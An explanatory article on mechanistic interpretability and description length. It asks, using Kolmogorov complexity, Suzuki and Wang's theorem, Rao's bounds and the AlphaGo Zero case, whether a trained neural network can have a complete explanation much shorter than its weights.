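# Whether neural networks admit explanations shorter than themselves

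## What it means for an explanation to be shorter than a network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a programmer. It starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs on many examples with the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the trained network is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed scheme for applying them. A small research network may have a few hundred weights, while a large language model, a network trained to predict how a text continues, can have hundreds of billions.

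Anyone with a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input, but usually even the people who trained it cannot say how it plays Go or answers a legal question. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what procedure a trained network's weights carry out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by the explanations it seeks. These must be about the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace causes from input to output without gaps, and be refutable by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that interpretability researchers, unlike physicists, can measure what they study exactly. A researcher can read every number in the network, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any part at will, and still not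 understand how the whole network works.

Some researchers doubt that a full explanation of this kind can ever be much shorter than the list of weights.

### Bonini's paradox

A version of the doubt is older than modern neural networks. Around 1960 Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote a computer simulation of an imaginary firm that made decisions such as how much to produce and what prices to charge. He could simulate many years of decisions in a short time and vary both the firm's decision procedures and its surroundings. But he found the model too complex to trace the firm's behaviour through it, and wrote, "We cannot explain completely the reasons why the firm behaves in a specific fashion."

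John Dutton and William Starbuck, who together spent six years trying to simulate one factory scheduler, gave the usual statement of Bonini's paradox: "As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes less understandable." They also wrote that as a model becomes more realistic, it becomes as hard to understand as the process it represents. The French poet Paul Valéry had made much the same point in 1942, when he wrote that what is simple is always false and what is not simple is unusable. *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* (Starbuck, 2004) describes how Starbuck came to name the paradox after Bonini, a fellow student who had finished his simulation while Starbuck abandoned his own.

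Bonini struggled to understand his own program, rather than the real firms it imitated, even though he could read every line of the code. This makes his case a closer match for neural networks than the general wording suggests. Starbuck also considers the obvious remedy of having the program record each calculation, but reports that the record contains so many tiny steps that making sense of it becomes a research problem of its own. A log of every multiplication inside a language model would present the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

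Applied to networks, the paradox becomes the objection that a complete account of a network would just reproduce the network, and any shorter account would be false somewhere. The paradox is about difficulty, which has no agreed unit, but the objection is about size, which has one and so can be stated exactly. A short program may explain nothing to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who hold that understanding is closely tied to compression, concede that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. They also conjecture, without argument, that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of such networks. Even if they are right, the explanation might be enormous.

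### The shortest program that prints a string

The standard measure of how short a description can get is Kolmogorov complexity. Any file, including a file of weights, is a string of zeros and ones. Fix a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and then stops, with no other input:

K(s) = min { length of p : program p prints s }

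A string of "01" repeated half a million times is a million bits long, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is tiny. A program can also print any string s by including it in full, so the complexity K(s) is at most the length of s plus the few bits that the print command takes up.

The definition seems to depend on the language, and it does, though only up to a constant. Suppose that s has a short program in language B. Someone working in language A can write an interpreter for B, attach the B program to it, and obtain a program in A that prints s. The cost is the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever s may be. The same trick works in the other direction, so there is a constant c, fixed by the two languages alone, with

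| K_A(s) − K_B(s) | ≤ c for every string s.

Under the invariance theorem, switching between universal description languages changes the length of a string's shortest description by at most a constant c, which does not depend on the string. This bound is less useful for short strings because, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns, c can be arbitrarily large. For example, one could design a language in which the single letter W prints the weights of a particular network. The network would then have a one-letter description, but the interpreter would have to contain the weights. The effect is milder with ordinary languages. A one-megabyte interpreter is negligible beside a 200-gigabyte weight file, but it is much larger than a network of a few hundred weights, so a claim about the description length of a very small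 network means little unless the language is specified.

The length of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows, just as it depends on the choice of language. An explanation for someone who knows trigonometry can use the word "cosine" without defining it. The formal counterpart is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string x when given another string y as input.

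A counting argument shows that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 8 strings of three bits but only 7 shorter strings (the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits). Each program prints at most one string, so at least one of the 8 has no program shorter than itself. In general, there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* notes that at least half of all strings therefore cannot be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three quarters cannot be shortened by more than two. Any given compression scheme shortens fewer than one string in a thousand by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty.

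That result applies to strings picked at random from all possible strings. Training does not pick weights that way, so the claim that a capable network must be incompressible needs a separate argument.

One cannot tell by looking at a string whether it has a short description. A million decimal digits of π and a record of a million coin flips both appear patternless, and someone who did not know π would probably think both were random. Yet a short program can compute the digits of π one after another, and to stop at the millionth it needs only the number one million, which takes 20 bits. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) puts the complexity of the first n bits of π at the order of log n for this reason. The coin flips almost certainly have no description appreciably shorter than a million bits.

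A sequence of flips from a biased coin is partly regular and partly random. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a million flips compress to about 470,000 bits, and hardly any further. The bias is the only regularity in the sequence, and one sentence can state it. The remaining bits record which flips came up tails, and they contain no structure to understand. A trained network might well be similar, though it might not. If it combines a modest amount of regularity with a great deal of accident, a complete description would be long, but everything worth knowing would fit on a few pages.

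No program can settle such questions by computing K. Suppose a program of a million bits returned K(s) for any string s. A loop could run that program on every string, from the shortest upwards, and print the first one whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many strings have shorter programs. The loop adds a few thousand bits at most, so a program of little more than a million bits would print a string that no program under two million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

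An upper limit on K is easy to find by compressing the file and adding the size of the decompressor. Lower limits are harder to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent system of axioms, there is a threshold above which the axioms cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to lie. A researcher can therefore show that a large network has a short description by producing one, but a researcher who believes that none exists has to argue from what the network can do or from the failure of attempts so far to find one.

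### The weights, the function and the behaviour

"A complete explanation of the network" is ambiguous, and the explanation's length depends a good deal on which meaning is intended. The phrase could mean a description from which one can recover the weights, a description of the function they compute (the output for every possible input), or a description of the network's behaviour only on a given set of inputs, such as English sentences that people actually write. Ayonrinde and Jaburi frame the field's goal in this last way, as explaining a network over a chosen part of the data.

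Each of these has its own shortest description. A program that contains the weights and runs the network also computes the function, so the function never needs a longer description than the weights do, apart from the constant cost of the code that runs the network. A program that is right on all inputs is right on the selected ones as well. Up to such constants, then,

K(behaviour on the chosen inputs) ≤ K(function) ≤ K(weights).

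The shortest description of a network's weights can be much longer than the shortest description of the function it computes. If a group of neurons (the small units that make up a network) has outgoing weights that are all zero, nothing those neurons compute affects the output. Setting their incoming weights with a million coin flips therefore adds about a million bits to the shortest description of the weights without changing the function. The order of the neurons within a layer is a less artificial example. Shuffling a layer of 1,000 neurons, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, so the choice of order can add about 8,500 bits to the description of the weights.

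An explanation can also be much shorter than a network if it only has to cover a limited set of inputs. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs and makes no mistakes on cats. The function it computes may be very complicated, but the program "answer cat" fully reproduces its behaviour on a set that contains only cats. A small set of inputs can also be explained by brute force, by running the network on each input and recording the outputs. This quickly becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word inputs.

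The cat example also shows the problem with requiring only that an explanation be short and give correct outputs. "Answer cat" doesn't describe how the network reaches its answer, and it is wrong when the input is a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation and the network to give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the values the network computes at each layer. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different procedures, but at most one of them can be a faithful account of how a third program sorts it. Matching the steps generally takes extra bits, so the shortest description of what a network does may leave out how it does it.

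### Length against accuracy

The discussion so far has assumed lossless compression, which recovers the original exactly. Scientific explanations are nearly always lossy, meaning they drop detail and accept some error. Once error is allowed, a network has a different shortest explanation for each level of accuracy, and greater accuracy requires a longer one. Engineers know this trade-off from compressing sound and images, and the theory that describes it is called rate-distortion theory.

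An online discussion among interpretability researchers includes an example with invented numbers. A language model with 100 billion weights reaches a loss of 2 nats, and a human-readable manual of 300 kilobytes accounts for a loss of 2.5 nats.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent. At 2.5 nats, the probability is 8.2 percent. So a reader who predicted text using only the manual would do somewhat worse than the model, but far better than chance.

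At two bytes per weight the model fills 200 gigabytes, so the manual is more than 600,000 times shorter. Whether that is a success depends on what the manual misses in the remaining half nat of loss. Blind guessing among 50,000 words would give a loss of 10.8 nats, and measured from there the manual recovers about 94 percent of what the model achieves. That percentage makes the manual look better than it is, because word frequencies and simple grammar already bring the loss well below 10.8, and everything that separates an excellent model from a mediocre one has to lie in the last stretch. A fairer comparison is with another network of 300 kilobytes. If that network also reached 2.5 nats, the manual would predict no better for its size than a small network, though people could still read the manual.

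The 2.5 nats measure how well the manual predicts the text, not how well it predicts the model. A manual could reach that score with sound linguistic rules that the model never uses, in which case it would describe English without explaining the network. Ruling this out requires comparing the manual's predictions with the model's, including the model's errors, and preferably comparing the intermediate steps as well.

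There is no general answer to how accurate an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose what precision means. They say both choices depend on the explanation's purpose. A rough account may be enough for monitoring a model or pushing its behaviour in some direction, but probably not for guaranteeing that it will never do a particular thing, since that behaviour may be rare enough to fall within the half nat that the manual leaves out.

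## The general argument that a complete explanation must be as large as the network

Few of the researchers who doubt that a capable network has a short, complete explanation set out their reasoning step by step. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The world is complex. No short set of rules settles which photographs contain a pedestrian, or what a good answer to an arbitrary question is.
2. A network can perform well in such a world only by storing much of this complexity in its weights.
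3. A complete explanation must contain whatever the network stores, since otherwise nobody could derive all of the network's behaviour from it.
4. What the network stores fills most of its weights.

If all four premises hold, a complete explanation is about as large as the network. Premise 4 often goes unstated, but the argument fails without it, because a terabyte of weights might contain only a few megabytes of information that affects the output. A complete explanation would then need only those megabytes.

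Critics dispute different parts of this argument. The claim that the world is complex looks weakest for artificial worlds such as Go, which Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording discuss, because the rules fit on a page. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. That conflicts with premise 2, or at least weakens it, since a network that has learned general rules needs far less room than one that stores every case. Premise 3 is hard to deny if "complete" is taken literally, though an explanation can still leave out what its reader already knows. Successfully compressing a network tests premise 4 directly. Many researchers accept the conclusion and settle for partial explanations.

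### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) base the argument on file sizes. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. They think it unlikely that anyone could describe the model's behaviour in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they reason, it might be possible to make the model orders of magnitude more efficient, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.

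The essay is probably right that one paragraph cannot explain the network. But a terabyte of weights is a billion times larger than a one-kilobyte paragraph, and an explanation could be any size in between. A one-megabyte explanation would be as long as a thick book and still a million times shorter than the weights. Engineers routinely work from documentation of that size without keeping all of it in mind. The essay's case against one-paragraph explanations is therefore much stronger than its case that an explanation must be as large as the network.

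The inference from a short explanation to a smaller model is sound up to a point. A complete explanation would amount to a program for the model's behaviour, so a short one would mean that a short program exists. But that program might run slowly, and nobody might have found it. Training produces weights that work, but not necessarily the most compact ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also report that models often keep much the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study patterns across many neurons instead of single components, but it is also some evidence against the idea that the weights are full of indispensable detail.

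In a 2018 interview, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. That is decent evidence against rules simple enough for a programmer to write down, but little evidence against a system of, say, 50,000 rules. No programmer would have found such a system by hand, yet it would still be far smaller than a large network.

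Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. They write that keeping only a model's main features makes the account of it much shorter, but loses the long tail of unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of the model's complexity handles those cases, and the risks often arise there. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain things tend to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions. The 300-kilobyte manual in the earlier example has this problem. A complete explanation would have to list the exceptions, and its length would depend on how many there are and whether they have patterns of their own, so it can't be inferred from the size of the weight file.

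The rest of the essay is about the field's track record. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe heat maps that were meant to show which parts of a picture a network relied on, but that barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. They also describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, a months-long study found neurons involved in a specific task, but those neurons accounted for the behaviour less well once the task's format changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes similar limitations. An analysis may find one pathway behind a behaviour without showing whether there are others, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of only one token at a time. These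 findings show that existing explanations are incomplete, but they don't show how long a complete one would be.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracing molecules. They recommend representation engineering, which looks across many neurons for patterns of activity that correspond to a property such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns.

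Direct replies to the essay are scarce. One reader, signing as John, commented that he had studied a small language model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. He reported that 13 of the 15 features he tested had almost no effect on the model's predictions, but that some groups of features that tended to activate together had effects two to seven times as large as that of the best single feature. He thought this blurred the line between bottom-up and top-down work. His experiment concerns the choice of units rather than the length of the explanation.

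Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the more general claim that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He allows that current methods may not succeed, and treats the doubts as a "call to action". This is a reason to keep trying, but it does not refute any of the four premises. Bonini's simulated firm was also a closed system that its author had built, and he still could not explain its behaviour.

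### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to replace such intuitions with a proof. They claim that no AI system and explanation can meet four conditions at once. Each condition has a formal counterpart:

- The environment is complex. Draw a prompt X and a correct answer Y from the environment, and let C(Y | X) be the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X. The average of C(Y | X) is large.
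- The AI performs well. Let Q(Y | X) be the probability that the AI gives answer Y to prompt X. The average of −log Q(Y | X), the log perplexity, is small. This is the loss from the previous section, added up over the whole answer.
- The explanation is interpretable. Suzuki and Wang do not try to define this. They only use the fact that an interpretable explanation has to be short.
- The explanation is completely faithful. A fixed program can compute from it the probability that the AI gives to any possible answer, as precisely as one likes.

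C is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that differs slightly from K. Faithfulness here concerns only the network's outputs, though Suzuki and Wang note that treating its internal values as part of the output extends faithfulness to the internal steps.

Let e be the explanation, |e| its length in characters, and L the largest number of bits that any character takes up. With E for the average, the theorem reads

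E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c.

The constant c does not depend on the AI, the prompt, or the answer. It is negative in the proof, so it loosens the bound. If we ignore the small terms, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the answer.

Two extreme environments illustrate the inequality. Suppose the correct answer is always a new series of a million coin flips. Its complexity is about a million bits, but no AI can predict it, so the log perplexity is also a million bits. The inequality then sets no minimum length for the explanation, which can just state that all answers are equally likely. Now suppose the correct answer is always the same patternless string of a million bits. An AI that has stored the string predicts it perfectly, so its log perplexity is zero, and any completely faithful explanation has to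 contain the string in some form. Suzuki and Wang use an example of this kind to show that the theorem is not vacuous.

The proof makes the explanation part of a program that prints the answer, Y. The explanation gives the probability of every possible answer, so one can divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each answer and as wide as its probability. A binary fraction can then pick out the stretch that belongs to Y. Narrower stretches generally need more digits, but at most −log Q(Y | X) + 4 are needed. A fixed decoder takes the explanation and the fraction, works through the answers until it reaches the right stretch, and prints Y. The full program consists of the decoder, the explanation, a marker for where the explanation ends, and the fraction. The inequality follows because the shortest program that prints Y cannot be longer than this one.

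Suzuki and Wang show why the environment should not be measured by the complexity of its whole distribution, even though that might seem more natural. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probability of each answer to each prompt. An AI with an explanation shorter than that program cannot match the true distribution exactly, but it can come arbitrarily close. They start with an AI that follows a simple formula. Then they build an environment that follows the same formula, except that it shifts a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another, and they choose a favoured answer with enormous Kolmogorov complexity. Any program for the environment's distribution must be long, because it could be used to find and print the favoured answer. The simple AI still performs almost perfectly, because the difference hardly ever matters.

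This counterexample also weakens premise 2 of the general argument, that good performance requires storing the complexity of the world. An environment can be arbitrarily complex and still be easy to handle if its complexity has little effect on performance, because the network only needs to store the complexity whose omission would lower its score.

Suzuki and Wang hypothesize, but do not prove, that real environments are complex in the way their theorem requires. In support, they observe that nobody could generate good text before large language models, which is close to what Hinton said about pedestrians. They conclude that researchers should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain only what matters for an application, and that rules for AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

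### What the theorem requires for a 500-token answer

Suzuki and Wang do not give a numerical value for their bound. The calculation below uses their figures for bits per character, model size and reading speed, but it is not their own.

The complexity of an answer cannot exceed its length by more than a constant. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token takes about 15.6 bits, so a 500-token answer takes about 7,800 bits. If we generously assume that the answer cannot be shortened at all, a model that predicts it with a loss of 2 nats per token has a log perplexity of about 1,440 bits. That leaves about 6,360 bits for the explanation, or about 900 ASCII characters at 7 bits each.

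Suzuki and Wang argue that weights are no use as an explanation because nobody could read them. A fairly small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years. The theorem's minimum is about 900 characters, which the same person could read in less than a minute. That is almost nine million times smaller than the weights and close to the length of the one-paragraph explanation that Hendrycks and Hiscott thought out of reach. The minimum would match the weights only if a single answer ran to more than four billion tokens.

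Ordinary English compresses well, so the true minimum is lower still, and the constant lowers it further. An image of a million pixels at 24 bits each raises the upper bound to 3 megabytes, which is still far less than the same small model's 7 gigabytes.

The theorem deals with one prompt at a time, whereas a complete explanation of the network must cover all of them. Suzuki and Wang reply that an explanation for all prompts must be at least as long as an explanation for any one, up to a constant. That is true, but it gives only the same 900-character minimum for the complete explanation, not the sum of the minimums for different prompts.

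One can try to strengthen the result by treating a huge batch of prompts as a single prompt and all the answers as one long answer. The explanation of the network does not get any longer, because it already covers every prompt, while the complexity of the combined answers can run to billions of bits. But the minimum length this sets for an explanation never exceeds the length of the shortest program for the network's function, since that program and a code for the answers are enough to print the whole batch. The minimum gets close to that length only if no other method compresses the answers much better than the network does. If a better predictor exists, it saves a few bits on every answer, and with enough answers the savings exceed the size of the predictor and the minimum drops to zero. The strengthened result therefore gives a large minimum only if we assume that no more compact account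 of the same answers exists, which is the point in dispute.

The theorem also covers only explanations that are completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang leave the case of slightly unfaithful ones to future work.

### What a complete explanation must match

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, compares the explanation only with the model and leaves out the environment. Rao treats the model as a function f and the explanation as a function g that approximates it, then asks how small the error can be if g has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most k bits. This minimum error never increases as k grows, and it stays above zero until k reaches K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, where it becomes zero.

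An explanation with no error on any input computes the same function as the model. It therefore has the same complexity as the model and cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that function. This short proof supports premise 3, that a complete explanation must contain whatever the network stores, but it comes very close to restating the definition.

Whether a complete explanation must be as large as the network then depends on K(f), which may be far smaller than the number of bits in the weights. The theorem also gives no bound on how much a shorter explanation must get wrong, because an explanation that fails on one input in a trillion counts as different from the model.

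Rao gives stronger results for particular classes of functions, including Lipschitz functions, whose output can change at most in proportion to the change in the input. For these, the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks. Exponential growth would make an explanation impractically large for a picture with thousands of pixels. But the result cannot apply to every Lipschitz function, since the function that always returns zero is Lipschitz and has a one-line description. It describes the worst case in the class, and training might well find much simpler functions. Rao also shows that explanations of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than explanations of the whole, and argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible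 error all at once.

### Chaitin's limit

Chaitin's theorem rules out proving, for any particular network, that K(f) exceeds a fixed threshold. If someone could prove that K(f) is large for a network, Rao's result would settle whether that network has an explanation shorter than itself.

Suppose that a system of axioms could prove that some particular string cannot be printed by any program shorter than a million bits. Then a program could generate every possible proof in turn, starting with the shortest, and check each one. It would stop at the first valid proof of this kind and print the string that the proof is about. The program needs to contain only the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million. If these take up fewer than a million bits, the program prints a string that, according to the proof, no program of its size can print. The axioms would then be inconsistent, because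 they could also prove, by a step-by-step account of the program's run, that it prints that string. So if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists.

The threshold is therefore roughly the length of the axioms and the proof checker. A checker for the usual axioms of mathematics fits in a few hundred lines of code, so the threshold is probably no more than some tens of kilobytes. Nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular 200-gigabyte file of weights, or the function the weights compute, has no description as short as one megabyte. The counting argument still shows that nearly all files of that size cannot be shortened appreciably.

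The complexity of the environment in Suzuki and Wang's theorem has a similar problem, because there is little hope of computing it in practice, as they acknowledge.

Evidence about a real network therefore has to come from attempts to compress it, and a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has found the pattern yet. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats the length of an explanation as something for researchers to measure and reduce. Automating this would require measures of faithfulness and complexity that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The paper also cautions that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of a human reader. A very short program might take too long to work through for anyone to learn from it.

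## Go: short training code and a player nobody can summarize

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more of the board than their opponent. Since 2016, programs built on neural networks have beaten the best human players, and nobody has written down how these networks choose their moves. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) used Go to argue that a trained network may have no compact description that a person could use, even though the code that trains it is short. Lillicrap had worked on one of the Go programs.

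### Three rules or too many to count

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Lillicrap and Kording think the number of rules for playing Go well is too large for anyone to know. They also describe the list as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

Suppose a player's skill is the sum of contributions from a million rules, ranked by usefulness. If each rule contributes half as much as the one before it, the first ten supply 99.9 percent of the skill, and a one-page manual listing them is nearly perfect. If the contribution of the k-th rule is proportional to 1/k, the first ten supply only 20 percent and the first thousand 52 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 240,000 rules. The rules in the one-page manual would still be correct, but a player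 who knew only those would lose to anyone who knew more of the list.

Lillicrap and Kording did not measure the tail for Go, but they cite as evidence that people have long tried to distill the game into instructional books, largely without success. They also point to the number of possible games, which exceeds 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸. Counting only games of 800 moves with 100 plausible choices at each still leaves 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them hardly helps.

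The number of possible games is weak evidence that Go has no short manual. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go. Yet a player can win from every winnable position with one rule, which is to write the heap sizes in binary and always leave an even number of ones in each column. If Go has no short manual, which nobody has proved, the reason must lie in how its positions relate to each other.

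Lillicrap and Kording expect systems with a broad range of abilities to be even harder to compress than a Go player, partly because much of what people know about ordinary things, such as balloons, consists of peculiarities with no pattern behind them. They report that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. That is hundreds of times fewer than the 60 million parameters of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but they report that people cannot understand the compressed versions either.

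### The recipe for AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, best tests the argument. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it learned without any human games. Its network takes a board position and the moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first its weights are random. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's own first choice. The program plays many games against itself, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the search's choices and the winners. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

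After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A second, larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

Since no outside data went in, the rules of Go, the training code and the random numbers used along the way determine the weights. A pseudorandom number generator can produce all the random numbers from one short seed. A program made up of these parts would print the weights, so

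K(weights) ≤ length of the rules + length of the training code + length of the seed.

The published architecture determines the size of the weights. The larger network has an input layer followed by 39 residual blocks of two layers each. Each of these layers has 256 filters, and each filter covers a 3-by-3 patch of the board in 256 channels. That makes 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights per layer and about 46 million across all the blocks. The rest of the network adds less than half a million. At four bytes per weight, the larger network takes up about 186 megabytes. The smaller one has 19 such blocks and takes up about 91 megabytes.

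Lillicrap and Kording estimate that the high-level code for such systems fills a few computer screens. That code calls on large software libraries, and a fair count must include the small part of them that it needs. If we allow a megabyte for everything, including the search, the arithmetic and the procedure for adjusting the weights, the code is still more than 180 times shorter than the larger network. A careful programmer could probably fit it into a tenth of a megabyte.

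For the recipe to reproduce the weights exactly, the whole run must be deterministic. The random number generator's seed must fix the starting weights, every random move, and the selection of positions for training. Additions must also happen in a fixed order, because computers round after each step and (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. When many machines play at once, their finished games must enter training in a fixed order too. A rounding difference can change one move, then the rest of the game, and eventually all the weights.

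Large training runs often violate these conditions. If DeepMind's did, a recipe for those particular weights would also need to record what happened by chance. Recording an arbitrary order for 4.9 million games takes up to 13 megabytes, and recording the rounding would add more. But one could repeat the training under deterministic conditions. There is no obvious reason the resulting network would play worse, and its weights would certainly have a short description. At least one superhuman Go player would then have a description hundreds of times shorter than its weight file. The general argument fails for Go because its first premise, that the world is complex, is false there.

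A large language model does not have this advantage, because its recipe includes the training text. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models in 2023 together with their training data. The largest has 12 billion weights, or 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it trained on about 300 billion tokens. With a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, that text takes up nearly 600 gigabytes. Compressed to 2 nats per token, it would still take up about 108 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the weights. This recipe therefore gives no useful upper limit on the complexity of the weights, although a shorter description may exist. A reader who already has the text again needs only the code and the seed.

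### Why a short recipe can take years to run

The training code is little help in explaining why AlphaGo Zero played a certain move. The code implies the answer, but deriving it takes a very long calculation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the three-day run evaluated positions about 1.6 trillion times. At the 0.4 seconds per move that Silver and colleagues report, one machine would need about twelve years just to play the games.

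Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity ignores this cost, whereas the time-bounded version limits the number of steps:

Kᵗ(s) = min { length of p : p prints s within t steps }.

The training recipe counts as a description of the weights only if the time limit t is long enough to run it. Under a shorter limit, the shortest description might be the weight file itself or some compressed form of it. The same network can therefore be highly compressible or nearly incompressible, depending on t.

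In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth. In one common formulation, the depth of a string is the shortest running time among programs that print it and are at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. A million coin flips and a million repetitions of "01" are both shallow, because their shortest programs print them quickly. A string is deep if a short program can print it but every program close to the shortest takes a long time to run. The weights of a Go network trained by self-play look deep, but nobody can be sure, because an equally short and much faster program may exist.

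Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the same puzzle. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess from the rules of the game and a simple algorithm, yet its weights hold megabytes of information. By standard measures, they should hold very little, because a deterministic computation cannot add more information than the length of its own program. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing time.

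Their definition considers every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X and runs within time T. It selects the program P* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P*, in bits, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The other term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer. The recorded games of a strong player may have high epiplexity. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator has almost none, even though a short program produced it, because a fast observer can do no better than treat it as random.

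In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues showed that a shortage of time can make the best description longer. They trained networks to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks that had to give the final state directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew, probably by recognising more of the patterns that move along the row and collide. Above a certain budget, a network that could work through the intermediate states did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly. The researchers think the network had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

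Go has a brute-force solution of the same kind. A short program could play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but it would never finish. AlphaGo Zero combines a network's stored knowledge with a limited search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and adding search raised it to 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Much of the player's strength therefore comes from search, which people understand, but every step of the search depends on the network's evaluation of positions, which they don't.

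Having the source code does not remove this difficulty. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner receives the simulator's code. The code helps an observer who has time to run it, but a Go student with AlphaGo Zero's training code and only an afternoon is no better off.

Epiplexity is limited evidence that networks are complex. Finzi and colleagues assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and prove that the epiplexity of some data then grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this is a very modest amount. Their larger figures come from training networks, so a better learning method could lower them. They also estimate that epiplexity makes up a tiny fraction of the information in web text, chess games and small images, and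 that over 99 percent of the information in the images is unpredictable. A language model may therefore need to store far less than the length of its recipe suggests.

### Understanding the learning rule instead

Lillicrap and Kording propose studying how a network learns, since the trained result may be impossible to summarise. They divide a system into compact principles (its architecture, its learning rule and the measure of error it minimises) and the data it learns from. They suggest that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, so the plan for how a brain grows and learns must be far more compact than everything the brain comes to know.

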